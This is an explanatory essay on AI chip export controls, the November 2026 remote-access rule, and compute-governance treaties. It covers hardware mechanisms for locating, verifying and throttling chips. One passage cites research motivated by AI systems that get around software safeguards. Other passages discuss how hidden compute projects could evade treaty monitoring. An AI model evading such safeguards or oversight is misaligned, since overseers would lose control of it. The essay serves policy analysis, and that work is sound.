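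The rental route was significant. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a new rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) It is an "interim final" rule, meaning it applies before the public has commented. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law to skip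 the usual notice and comment. Comments close on January 19, 2027.

The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), now requires a supplier to get a licence for advanced chips if it knows that they are going to a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. This adds a new end use to those that require a licence, but the rule still does not treat a rental as an export. The requirement applies to data centres anywhere overseas. It also covers customers from Macau and from the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including Iran and North Korea.

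"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing. In H100s, that is

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

With Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, a data centre would reach the limit at around 330 chips.

758 H100s running at 40% of their top speed perform about 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second. They would need a little over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach the American states' threshold of 10^26. A Chinese developer renting just under the limit therefore could not train a model on the scale of the largest American ones, but it could train one like Trinity Large, which took 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, in about seven weeks.

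The limit seems likely to restrict training more than inference, because it applies to a single data centre or to "linked" data centres, meaning sites networked to share work as a unified whole. Training one large model across several sites would probably link them, but sites that answer users' questions need not be linked, because each answer is a separate job. A Chinese company might therefore rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites and run its models on 7,000 chips without anyone needing a licence.

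The table applies the rule to some invented cases, assuming that nothing else about the buyer requires a licence.

| Case | Licence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s to a company in Shanghai | Yes | Destination |
| 100 H100s to the Paris subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes | End user |
| 100 H100s to a Malaysian company with no Chinese customers | Yes, since November | Destination added by the new rule |
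| 100 H100s to an American company's data centre in Malaysia with no Chinese customers | No, given regular reports | Exemption for companies with US headquarters |
| Chips for a French data centre that will rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer | Yes, since November | End use: 15.8 million TPP |
| The same data centre, renting out 500 | No | 7.9 million TPP |
| The same data centre, renting out 1,000 to run a Chinese online shop's recommendations | No | Exemption for commercial recommender systems |

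The last case could be hard to police. Chips used for recommender systems can also train a language model, so a supplier would have to know what its customer was actually running. The bureau exempts recommender systems because it considers them less of a threat to national security.

The rule can also apply to a data centre that already has its chips. If it starts serving Chinese companies above the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Those already serving such customers have 90 days from the effective date to get one. The bureau promises to review applications case by case, so the rule could amount to a near-ban or a formality, depending on who reviews them.

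The second main provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter licensing.

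The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips manufactured abroad. It formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model parameters. Morrison Foerster notes that the bureau makes some "contestable" statements about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. Companies that relied on the old reading of the law may now worry about past deals as well as future ones.

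### Why timelines divide people

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, traces the dispute over controls to a disagreement about what happens when AI can build its own successors without human help. If the leader gains a decisive advantage, the United States has a short time to use its lead in compute. If the effects are gradual, delaying China by a few years matters less and the drawbacks of doing so matter more.

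Anthropic take the first view. They expect transformative AI by 2028 and think that tighter controls, combined with action against Chinese companies that copy American models' abilities, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up. Anthropic also argue that a lead in compute grows by itself, because researchers need compute to discover better algorithms. As AI does more of this research, they expect the side with more chips to find more improvements.

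Someone can support the same policy without expecting AI to improve itself. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, defended the controls before another Senate committee as a way to preserve America's technological, economic and military advantages. Those advantages are worth having on almost any timeline, although how much is worth giving up for them depends on the timeline.

Nvidia lead the opposition. Rhodium report that Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive until November 2026, regards self-improving AI as part of AI's normal development. On that view, tighter controls push China to make its own chips sooner, while sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In May 2025 Huang called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50% in four years. Nvidia obviously want those sales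 back, but Chinese customers who can't buy American chips do give Huawei a market it would otherwise have to compete for.

Other American firms bear costs too. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* cites a 2024 New York Federal Reserve study that found the controls impose significant costs on the companies whose technology they are meant to protect. The paper expresses particular concern about makers of chipmaking equipment, one of the few parts of the industry where the United States still does advanced manufacturing. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that extending controls to remote access would probably limit innovation at home as well.

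Anthropic responds to the self-reliance objection that China began its big chip programmes years before 2022, so it would have sought independence anyway. It cites an analysis in which Huawei's production, measured in total processing performance, comes to 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China also lacks the most advanced lithography machines and cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

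These figures are good evidence about the next two years but much weaker evidence about 2035, because building a chip industry takes a long time and a country's output can rise while its share falls. Huang could be right that controls hasten Chinese self-reliance, and Anthropic could be right that self-reliance will come too late to matter, in which case they disagree mainly about which years are important.

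### Rhodium's scenarios for 2027 and 2030

Rhodium compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. In its first scenario, Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud providers. In the second, the government enforces controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows how many times as much compute the United States would have as Chinese companies.

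| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement clearly gives the US the larger advantage in 2027. By 2030, China's own chip production matters as much as American policy. Under strict enforcement, fast growth in Chinese output cuts the US advantage from 17-fold to fivefold.

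Suppose Nvidia's Huang is completely right about self-reliance, and strict controls make Chinese production grow quickly while looser ones keep it slow. By the table's figures, the United States would still have five times China's compute in 2030 under either policy, and its lead in 2027 would be larger under strict controls. The case for looser controls would therefore have to rest on what happens after 2030, or on the money and influence that sales bring in the meantime.

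The argument that renting out compute gives Washington influence has some merit. The United States can't take back a chip sold to China, but an American cloud provider can see who its customers are and end a rental. In a crisis, Washington could therefore cut off some of the Chinese compute in the first scenario. The strategy fails if Beijing refuses to become dependent, and Rhodium expect it to keep pursuing self-reliance. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company, quoted in Anthropic's paper, dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow that effort.

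Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would double the compute gap in 2027, from sixfold to twelvefold. If algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every eight months, as Ho, Besiroglu and their co-authors estimated, a developer with half as much compute is set back by eight months. If the compute needed instead falls sixfold a year, the setback is under five months.

Even that arithmetic is only a rough guide. It implies that a sixfold compute gap should put China 12 to 21 months behind, but Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American models led by "at least several months". Distillation from American models explains some of the difference. National totals are also a poor measure of how much compute any one company can devote to its best model. So a government that doubled its compute advantage might not double its lead.

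Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two scenarios, because worries about Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology figures in the White House will keep Washington from committing fully to either. It also concludes that either policy requires the government to stop smuggling and unregulated rental first. Selling access to American chips brings little influence if customers can get the same chips from a smuggler.

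### Amodei's case for controls and a slowdown

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has consistently supported chip controls, but his reasons have changed. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a surprisingly capable model in January 2025, he wanted controls to stop China from taking a "commanding lead", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*. By autumn 2026 he also wanted them to give American companies room to slow down.

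The newer argument begins with safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer because AI now helps to build AI, and that the methods for controlling it need time to catch up. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes independent evaluators inside each company, then limits on the rate of progress within democratic countries, and finally coordination with China.

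If American developers slow down and China does not, their lead shrinks. Developers who are six months ahead and delay for a year end up six months behind, but with an 18-month lead they could delay for a year and still be ahead. The controls are meant to make the lead long enough for such a delay. Anthropic hopes to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, about as long as the delay Amodei wants.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. Betz (2026) reports, in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, that a week later Amodei was willing to support a pause if it included a verifiable freeze in China. A freeze that China joined would remove the objection about authoritarian states, but not Amodei's other reasons, which are the benefits of AI and a belief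 that companies can build it safely.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", agrees that powerful AI may come soon but puts the steps in a different order. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that getting the risk very low will take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead over China, even one extended by export controls. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Lifland would try to slow China down only if that failed and China seemed determined to race.

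This disagreement is about how hard the safety problem is. People who think one or two more years would be enough to solve it can hope that export controls will provide that time. But anyone who expects it to take ten years needs a treaty, and has to consider whether the controls make a treaty harder to reach.

### China's objections and the countries in between

The Chinese government objects to the controls whatever their purpose. After the November rule, a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, accused Washington of overstretching national security to hold back China's technology industries. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) also reports the complaint of "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States applies its law to dealings between other countries. The term fairly describes a rule that can require a French data centre to get American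 permission before serving a Chinese customer. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

Beijing had reacted similarly to Amodei's first essay. In *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang complains that Amodei admits a slowdown would need China's cooperation while asking for restrictions to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University adds that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Nvidia and Anthropic each recommend the policy that suits their business, which is a reason to check their arguments but doesn't refute them.

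Chinese officials say they want AI governance. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) mentions Xi Jinping's call for a global framework and an article by the head of the Ministry of State Security supporting a system for managing AI risks. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, asks from Beijing's perspective what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States is restricting China's access to compute.

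In September 2026, with chip controls in place, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline requires little of either side and either can ignore it, so this does not show that China would accept limits on its best models under the same conditions. Anthropic thinks China will be more willing to engage when the United States is far ahead. But China might equally conclude that a freeze would lock in its inferior position, and a larger American lead would then make a deal less attractive.

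A dispute between two other countries disadvantages Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though the bureau does not accuse them of building dangerous AI. A Thai company now needs a licence for chips that an American competitor can install in Bangkok without one, as long as the required reports are filed. Thailand Business News' *Washington's New AI Chip Mandate Tests Thailand's Tech Ambitions* (2026) also points to new compliance duties for cloud providers that may have restricted customers. People in these countries could accept all of Amodei's forecasts and still object to unequal access to computing power.

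### Winning the race or slowing it down

In a June 2026 essay reported by Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wrote that chip controls have "a common-sense appeal" across the political spectrum. This is largely true in the United States. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejects any moratorium because it would lose the race with China, while Amodei wants American companies to slow down, but the fear of losing a lead to China is central to both positions. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes several Chinese commentators who think the dispute over speed hides a shared wish to contain China.

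People who want to win the AI race and people who want room to slow AI development can support the same export controls, at the same level of strictness. Their agreement lasts as long as the United States is ahead, China still needs American chips, and nobody has offered a deal.

If the controls work and the American lead grows to two years, people who want to win will have what they wanted and can use the lead to go faster. A slowdown would still require limits on American companies, which many supporters of chip controls will oppose. Johnson, for example, thinks that AI companies can regulate themselves. By supporting the controls, Amodei's side therefore risks helping to build the lead and then failing to persuade anyone to use it to slow down.

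If China learns to make enough good chips, the controls will lose much of their value to both groups. The first group would probably want more spending and fewer rules at home, while the second would have to negotiate with Beijing with less to offer.

Supporters of export controls would split most sharply if China offered a verifiable freeze in return for access to chips. Lifland would presumably want to explore the offer. Amodei would have to choose between two of his stated aims, coordinating with China and keeping export controls in place. Anyone who backs the controls in order to win would refuse. CSIS describes an older practice in which Washington did not trade controls away in negotiations but did adjust them when an adversary's behaviour changed. A verifiable freeze might count as such a change.

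Enforcement has the best chance of remaining a point of agreement despite these disputes. Rhodium found that both of its scenarios require the government to stop smuggling and unregulated rental, and nobody could verify a freeze without knowing where the chips are. Location verification built into chips would help with all of these tasks. But a freeze would also require checks on chips in American data centres, which export controls do not cover.

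## Hardware mechanisms and treaties that limit compute

Inspectors policing a freeze on AI development in both the United States and China would have to locate chips, check whether they are training new models, and stop any prohibited training. Hardware mechanisms could help with all three tasks. Some monitor chips by locating them or measuring their use. Others verify what a data centre's owner declares, or enforce a rule by slowing or stopping the chips.

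Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates twenty mechanisms by how close they are to working. The table shows the main ones.

| Job | Usable now | Needs engineering | Needs research | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Cloud billing records, power meters, trade data | Location checks by signal delay, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers | Meters inside chips | – |
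| Verification | Physical inspection | Basic checks using security features already in chips | Proof of how a developer trained a model | Training runs that start only when several parties approve |
| Enforcement | Ending cloud access, export controls | Limits on cluster size | Off-switches, expiring licences | Limits on networking between chips |

Ansari's main finding is that the tools governments could use today mostly depend on companies cooperating, while a treaty between rivals needs tools that work without cooperation. Most of those are still being researched. For example, software that classifies computing jobs has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to hide what they are doing. A power meter can reveal a large computing site, but not whether it is training AI or modelling the climate.

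Physical inspection needs no new technology, and nuclear inspectors have long experience of it. But it takes a lot of labour, and inspectors can't watch every site all the time.

Meters inside chips would be less intrusive. Engineers have proposed small security circuits that count down an allowance of calculations. Ten thousand of them, at under 40,000 transistors each, would take up less than 1% of an H100. The obstacle is time, because there is no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. A programme that began now would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, too late for anyone who expects powerful AI in 2028. There would be plenty of time if powerful AI arrived in 2045, but by then chip manufacturing may be too widespread for a few governments to require the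 circuits everywhere.

### Locating chips

The simplest location check measures time. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A chip that replies within 4 milliseconds is therefore at most 600 kilometres from the server. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is far away, because it may be close by on a poor connection.

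The location check uses the timing of a chip's signed reply to calculate the chip's maximum distance from a server. The government has to trust the people who run the servers and trust that the signing key has never left the chip. The chip's owner has to trust that the check reveals nothing except location. According to a study that Ansari cites, several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. Engineers have already demonstrated the method on H100s (Dorsey, 2026, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*).

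Congress may soon require something similar. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, partly because the Bureau of Industry and Security has too few people to track chips through many countries and companies (Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). A House committee approved the bill by voice vote in March 2026, a week after a co-founder of the server company Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to add the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On December 3, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip measures for that bill (Political Wire's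 *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)).

The Chip Security Act may not lead to location tracking even if it passes. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the House committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism and lets it choose periodic audits instead of location signals. Rehman, who has no legal training, thinks a year is too long and objects that the text does not require surprise inspections, which are standard for nuclear sites.

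Nvidia's position is unclear. Its trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

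Nvidia's Jensen Huang had also doubted that there was a problem to solve. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* quotes him as seeing "no evidence" of smuggling to China in spring 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of that year, roughly a third of China's compute. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip. The estimate's 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

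Location checks have support from people with different priorities. Dorsey wrote in favour of them for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns on AI safety, argues that they would let American companies export more, because officials could approve sales with less fear that the chips would be diverted. The checks can appeal both to people who want fewer chips in China and to people who want more American chips everywhere else.

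### Checking what a data centre does

A chip's location doesn't show what it is calculating. Under a treaty, each government would want to know whether the other's data centres were training forbidden models, but neither would let foreign inspectors read its companies' data. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* and *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describe a way around this:

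1. Devices called network taps copy the data passing along a data centre's cables.
2. The operator turns each piece of data into a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the data. The operator signs the hashes and gives them to the inspectors, but keeps the data.
3. The inspectors later choose some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator loads the matching data into a secure computer with no outside connection, which checks it against the hashes and repeats the calculations.
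5. The computer releases only an answer in an agreed form, for example that the chips were running an approved model.

The inspectors have to trust the secure computer to give a true answer, and the operator has to trust it to reveal nothing else. The designers would repeat and cross-check the calculations so that both sides don't have to trust the same chip. Both sides would have to trust only simple analogue components that either can examine.

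Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If a fraction f of the records is false and the inspectors check n of them, their chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of records are false, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of catching the operator, even if there are millions of records. But the method covers only data centres that have taps, so it can't detect hidden data centres.

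According to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, taps on the connections between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the site's value, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Far more data moves between the chips inside, so taps there are harder to build and would probably have to be introduced in stages.

Operators could add taps to existing data centres without waiting years for new chips, which may be why some researchers are more hopeful than Ansari. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes pessimistic assumptions about both technology and politics, and still concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they tried seriously. This forecast assumes a large programme to design and install special verification hardware, which is not yet available to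 buy, but it suggests that the gap Ansari found is partly due to a lack of money and effort.

### Slowing or stopping chips

An enforcement mechanism could make chips depend on regular permission. An authority signs a digital licence that lasts for a limited time, and a circuit in the chip checks the signature. The chip works normally until the licence runs out. In one proposal, it then drops to 1% of its usual performance if nobody renews the licence. The authority has to trust that the circuit is intact, and the owner has to trust whoever holds the signing key not to misuse the power to make an expensive data centre useless.

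A milder version would slow chips without stopping them. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an Nvidia A100 chip and restricted its use of a fast on-chip memory, which requires negligible extra circuitry. Making that memory respond eight times more slowly cut the speed of a calculation typical of text generation by 80%. Shrinking it to an eighth of its size had a similar effect on processing a prompt but almost none on generating the answer, so an operator could target one kind of work.

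Ma and Forzani worry mainly about AI systems that get around software safeguards. They assume that nobody can alter the chip, which is reasonable when the opponent is a program but less reasonable when the opponent is a government that owns the chip. They also leave it to others to detect the misbehaviour that would trigger the slowdown.

Another option is to limit how many chips can work together, but such limits become less useful as training spread across many sites becomes more practical.

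Nvidia objects much more clearly to remote shutdown than to location checks. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips have no kill switches or back doors and should not have any, because criminals and hostile states could exploit them. China worries that the United States itself would use such a feature. Days before Reber's statement, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking in exported chips.

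These objections will matter for any treaty. A Chinese buyer has little reason to accept a chip that Washington can switch off, and would be more likely to buy from Huawei. Ansari suggests that several governments could share the power to disable chips, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

### MIRI's draft treaty

Proposals for a worldwide limit on compute are older than most of this technology. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development that uses principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. MIRI has since written a more detailed text.

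*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban's threshold is a tenth of the EU's threshold for reporting duties and a hundredth of the American one. The ban would have prohibited the training of Trinity Large, which used 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, too little to trigger the EU's systemic-risk duties or the American state laws. People could keep using existing models, and the draft makes exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

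The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could gather its own evidence about the other. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips, and governments would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take five years to perform 10^24 FLOP.

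Under the draft, inspections would start before the mechanisms that Ansari classes as research are ready. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored sites, while governments developed tamper-resistant features in chips so that inspectors could later visit less often. The system would therefore be much more intrusive at the start.

It also restricts research on more capable AI, which many people who accept limits on chips would find harder to support. Scher and colleagues say they dislike this too, but think the ban would fail without the restriction. They assume that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. After three years, a run of 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP could match what now takes 10^24 FLOP, and the legal cluster of 16 chips could complete it in about ten weeks. Eventually home computers would be enough, and Scher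 and colleagues do not want anyone to monitor those.

Governments would enforce the research rules through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues consider this practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That argument has weakened since November 2025, because AI systems now do a growing share of AI research and the treaty would let existing models keep running. Scher and colleagues had already warned that once AI could automate much of its own development, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would be more invasive.

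They think the halt might have to last for decades, until researchers have a long record of solving alignment problems. They concede that it would mean giving up real benefits and the American lead, and that there is no political will for it yet.

### Plan A's moving ceiling

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario that describes what the group thinks governments should do rather than what it predicts they will do. In the scenario, government action delays the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

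Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, describes a deal between the United States and China that would hold even if both tried to cheat. The two countries first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because few companies can design or make them. They then find the existing chips by using customer records and looking for large data centres, which are hard to hide. Nearly all the chips go to licensed sites where each side can audit the other. The essay estimates that the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready.

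In the plan described in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, companies continue to train and sell models at these sites, below a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. Companies must publish their research methods, and nobody may release new open-weight models. In the mid-2030s, progress stops at about the level of the most brilliant humans, and AI systems at that level work on alignment inside secure data centres before anyone builds something more capable.

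Plan A and MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, require much the same inspections but treat chips very differently. MIRI's draft limits both the scale of training and AI research. Plan A holds back software but allows the world's stock of chips to grow about ten-thousandfold between 2030 and 2040.

This is partly because the AI Futures Project doesn't expect an agreement to last. The Astral Codex Ten essay points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. A halt that collapsed before achieving anything would only postpone the race, so Plan A is meant to go as fast as safety allows.

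### Hidden chips and broken deals

Plan A gives numerical estimates for the ways it could fail. It describes these as best guesses, and members of the team that wrote it disagree about some of them.

| Estimate | Figure | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips that governments can locate | 98.5% | Most are in huge data centres, and sales records lead to the rest |
| Compute of a hidden project | About 500,000 H100-equivalents, against some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029 | One branch of the scenario, in which China diverts chips before the deal |
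| Chance that a hidden project builds AI better than top human experts, undetected, before 2040 | About 10% | Strict monitoring of legal chips and models, and about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal |
| Chance that the deal dissolves or badly weakens by then | About 50% | The authors' political judgement |

The 98.5% and 500,000 figures don't match. If 1.5% of 200 million H100-equivalents stayed hidden, the hidden total would be 3 million, not 500,000. The paper's 80% range for what China could divert without leaving clear evidence is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, or 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that the United States carries out its side competently. So 98.5% looks like a cautious figure, based on diversion near the high end of the range, while a project of 500,000 is towards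 the low end. A larger hidden project would presumably have a better chance than 10%.

Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of smuggled chips, 660,000, already exceeds the number in that hidden project. Many of those chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres that inspectors could find, and all of them will be old by 2029. Still, sales records have failed to track that many chips before, and Plan A relies on those records to find any chips outside giant data centres.

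By the paper's estimates, politics is a much bigger threat to a treaty than hidden chips. A 50% chance of failure over the eleven years from 2029 to 2040 equals a steady risk of about 6% a year. At that rate, a treaty meant to last thirty years would have only a 15% chance of surviving. MIRI could reply that governments frightened enough to sign its treaty would be more committed to keeping it. But anyone who accepts the 6% figure has a strong reason to prefer a plan that finishes early.

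Hidden chips become more dangerous as algorithms improve. The hidden project in the table has a four-hundredth of the world's compute at the start of 2029. If it could use algorithms that improved threefold a year, then after about five and a half years it could do as much with its chips as the whole world could at the start. This is the main reason Plan A gets its progress from chips in legal data centres, which can't leak to a hidden project as algorithms can.

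That defence depends on slowing the research, and critics doubt that Plan A slows it enough. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that if researchers can still publish freely, somebody will probably find an algorithm good enough for superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wanted security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for sharing discoveries.

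Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, was open to tighter rules but thought that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and developers' safety claims. Someone else replied that if discoveries were shared only between Washington and Beijing, and both knew how to build superintelligence on a few chips, each could do it without the other noticing, so neither could trust the deal. Others replied that most past efficiency gains have depended on large amounts of compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found, so a hidden project would get less from a new algorithm than the threefold figure implies. A treaty would still have to withstand a single discovery that didn't require much compute.

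### The overhang argument

Another objection to a cap is that it might make AI more dangerous when it ends. Suppose that while a cap holds, the stock of chips grows h-fold a year and algorithms improve g-fold. After T years, the most powerful training run that developers could carry out has grown by a factor of

(h × g)^T

When a compute cap is lifted, developers can use all the progress that built up under it at once. This unused potential is called an overhang. If algorithms improved threefold a year with no growth in chips, lifting a cap after five years would allow a 243-fold jump. Without the cap, people would have had five years to notice and respond to the same progress.

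The usual reply, which also follows from the formula, is that the overhang depends on what the treaty lets grow. A ban on chip production keeps h at 1, and a halt to research keeps g at 1. Scher and colleagues restrict research but leave existing chips in place, and they admit that a country which abandoned the treaty could then move quickly. If governments had dismantled the chips and factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and they hope that inspections and the threat of enforcement will deter countries from leaving.

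A cap could also lead to fewer chips by reducing the incentive to buy them. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* observes that revenue from AI companies' current products funds the huge build-up of chips. If a treaty made those products less profitable, the world might end up with fewer chips than it would have had in a race.

That reply doesn't work for Plan A, which builds up chips on purpose. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson, a researcher who commented on a draft of the plan, calculates how fast an intelligence explosion would be if the deal broke down. The stock of compute would grow about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030 would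 take two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. Companies would also have published algorithms that the treaty forbade them to use, and a country that broke the deal could adopt them immediately.

A commenter on the essay replied that extra compute can't speed up everything, because some experiments take a week no matter how much compute is available. Even if just a tenth of the year's work were like this, the explosion would take at least about five weeks. This is a fair objection to the 14-hour figure, but five weeks would still leave governments very little time to react.

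The AI Futures Project's main answer is a threat known as mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, where the other side could easily reach them. Each country's chips would stop unless its rival kept sending them permission to run. If either country cheated, the other would withhold permission and destroy the cheater's data centres.

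Davidson doubts that the threat would work. Detecting a violation might take days, which could be too long. Destroying the data centres would not be enough, because the cheating country could use its factories and robots to build more, so the victim would have to destroy those too. That would mean wrecking most of both countries' economies, knowing that the cheating country might already have taken what it needed. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking. Here the same fear would discourage the victim from carrying out the threat, even though the deal depends on it doing so.

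Davidson's alternative is to freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, whereas nobody would want to destroy chips already built. The drawbacks are that software leaks to hidden projects and that the most efficient future systems may reason in ways people can't read. Davidson leans towards this option but isn't sure. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant guessed that tight limits on chip supply could provide 15 to 30 more years even if research continued.

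How much the overhang matters depends on what someone expects to happen without a treaty. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster can't do much more harm. If the risk is 10%, and a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion without a treaty, then building up chips under a fragile deal could make things much worse.

### Who could sign up

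Support for a treaty depends more on the forecast for AI than support for location checks does. The Astral Codex Ten essay accepts that the case for Plan A is wrong if AI brings only "a few cool gee-whiz" innovations in the 2040s. Someone who expects that future would have to accept inspections, restricted research and a slower industry to prevent an outcome they don't expect.

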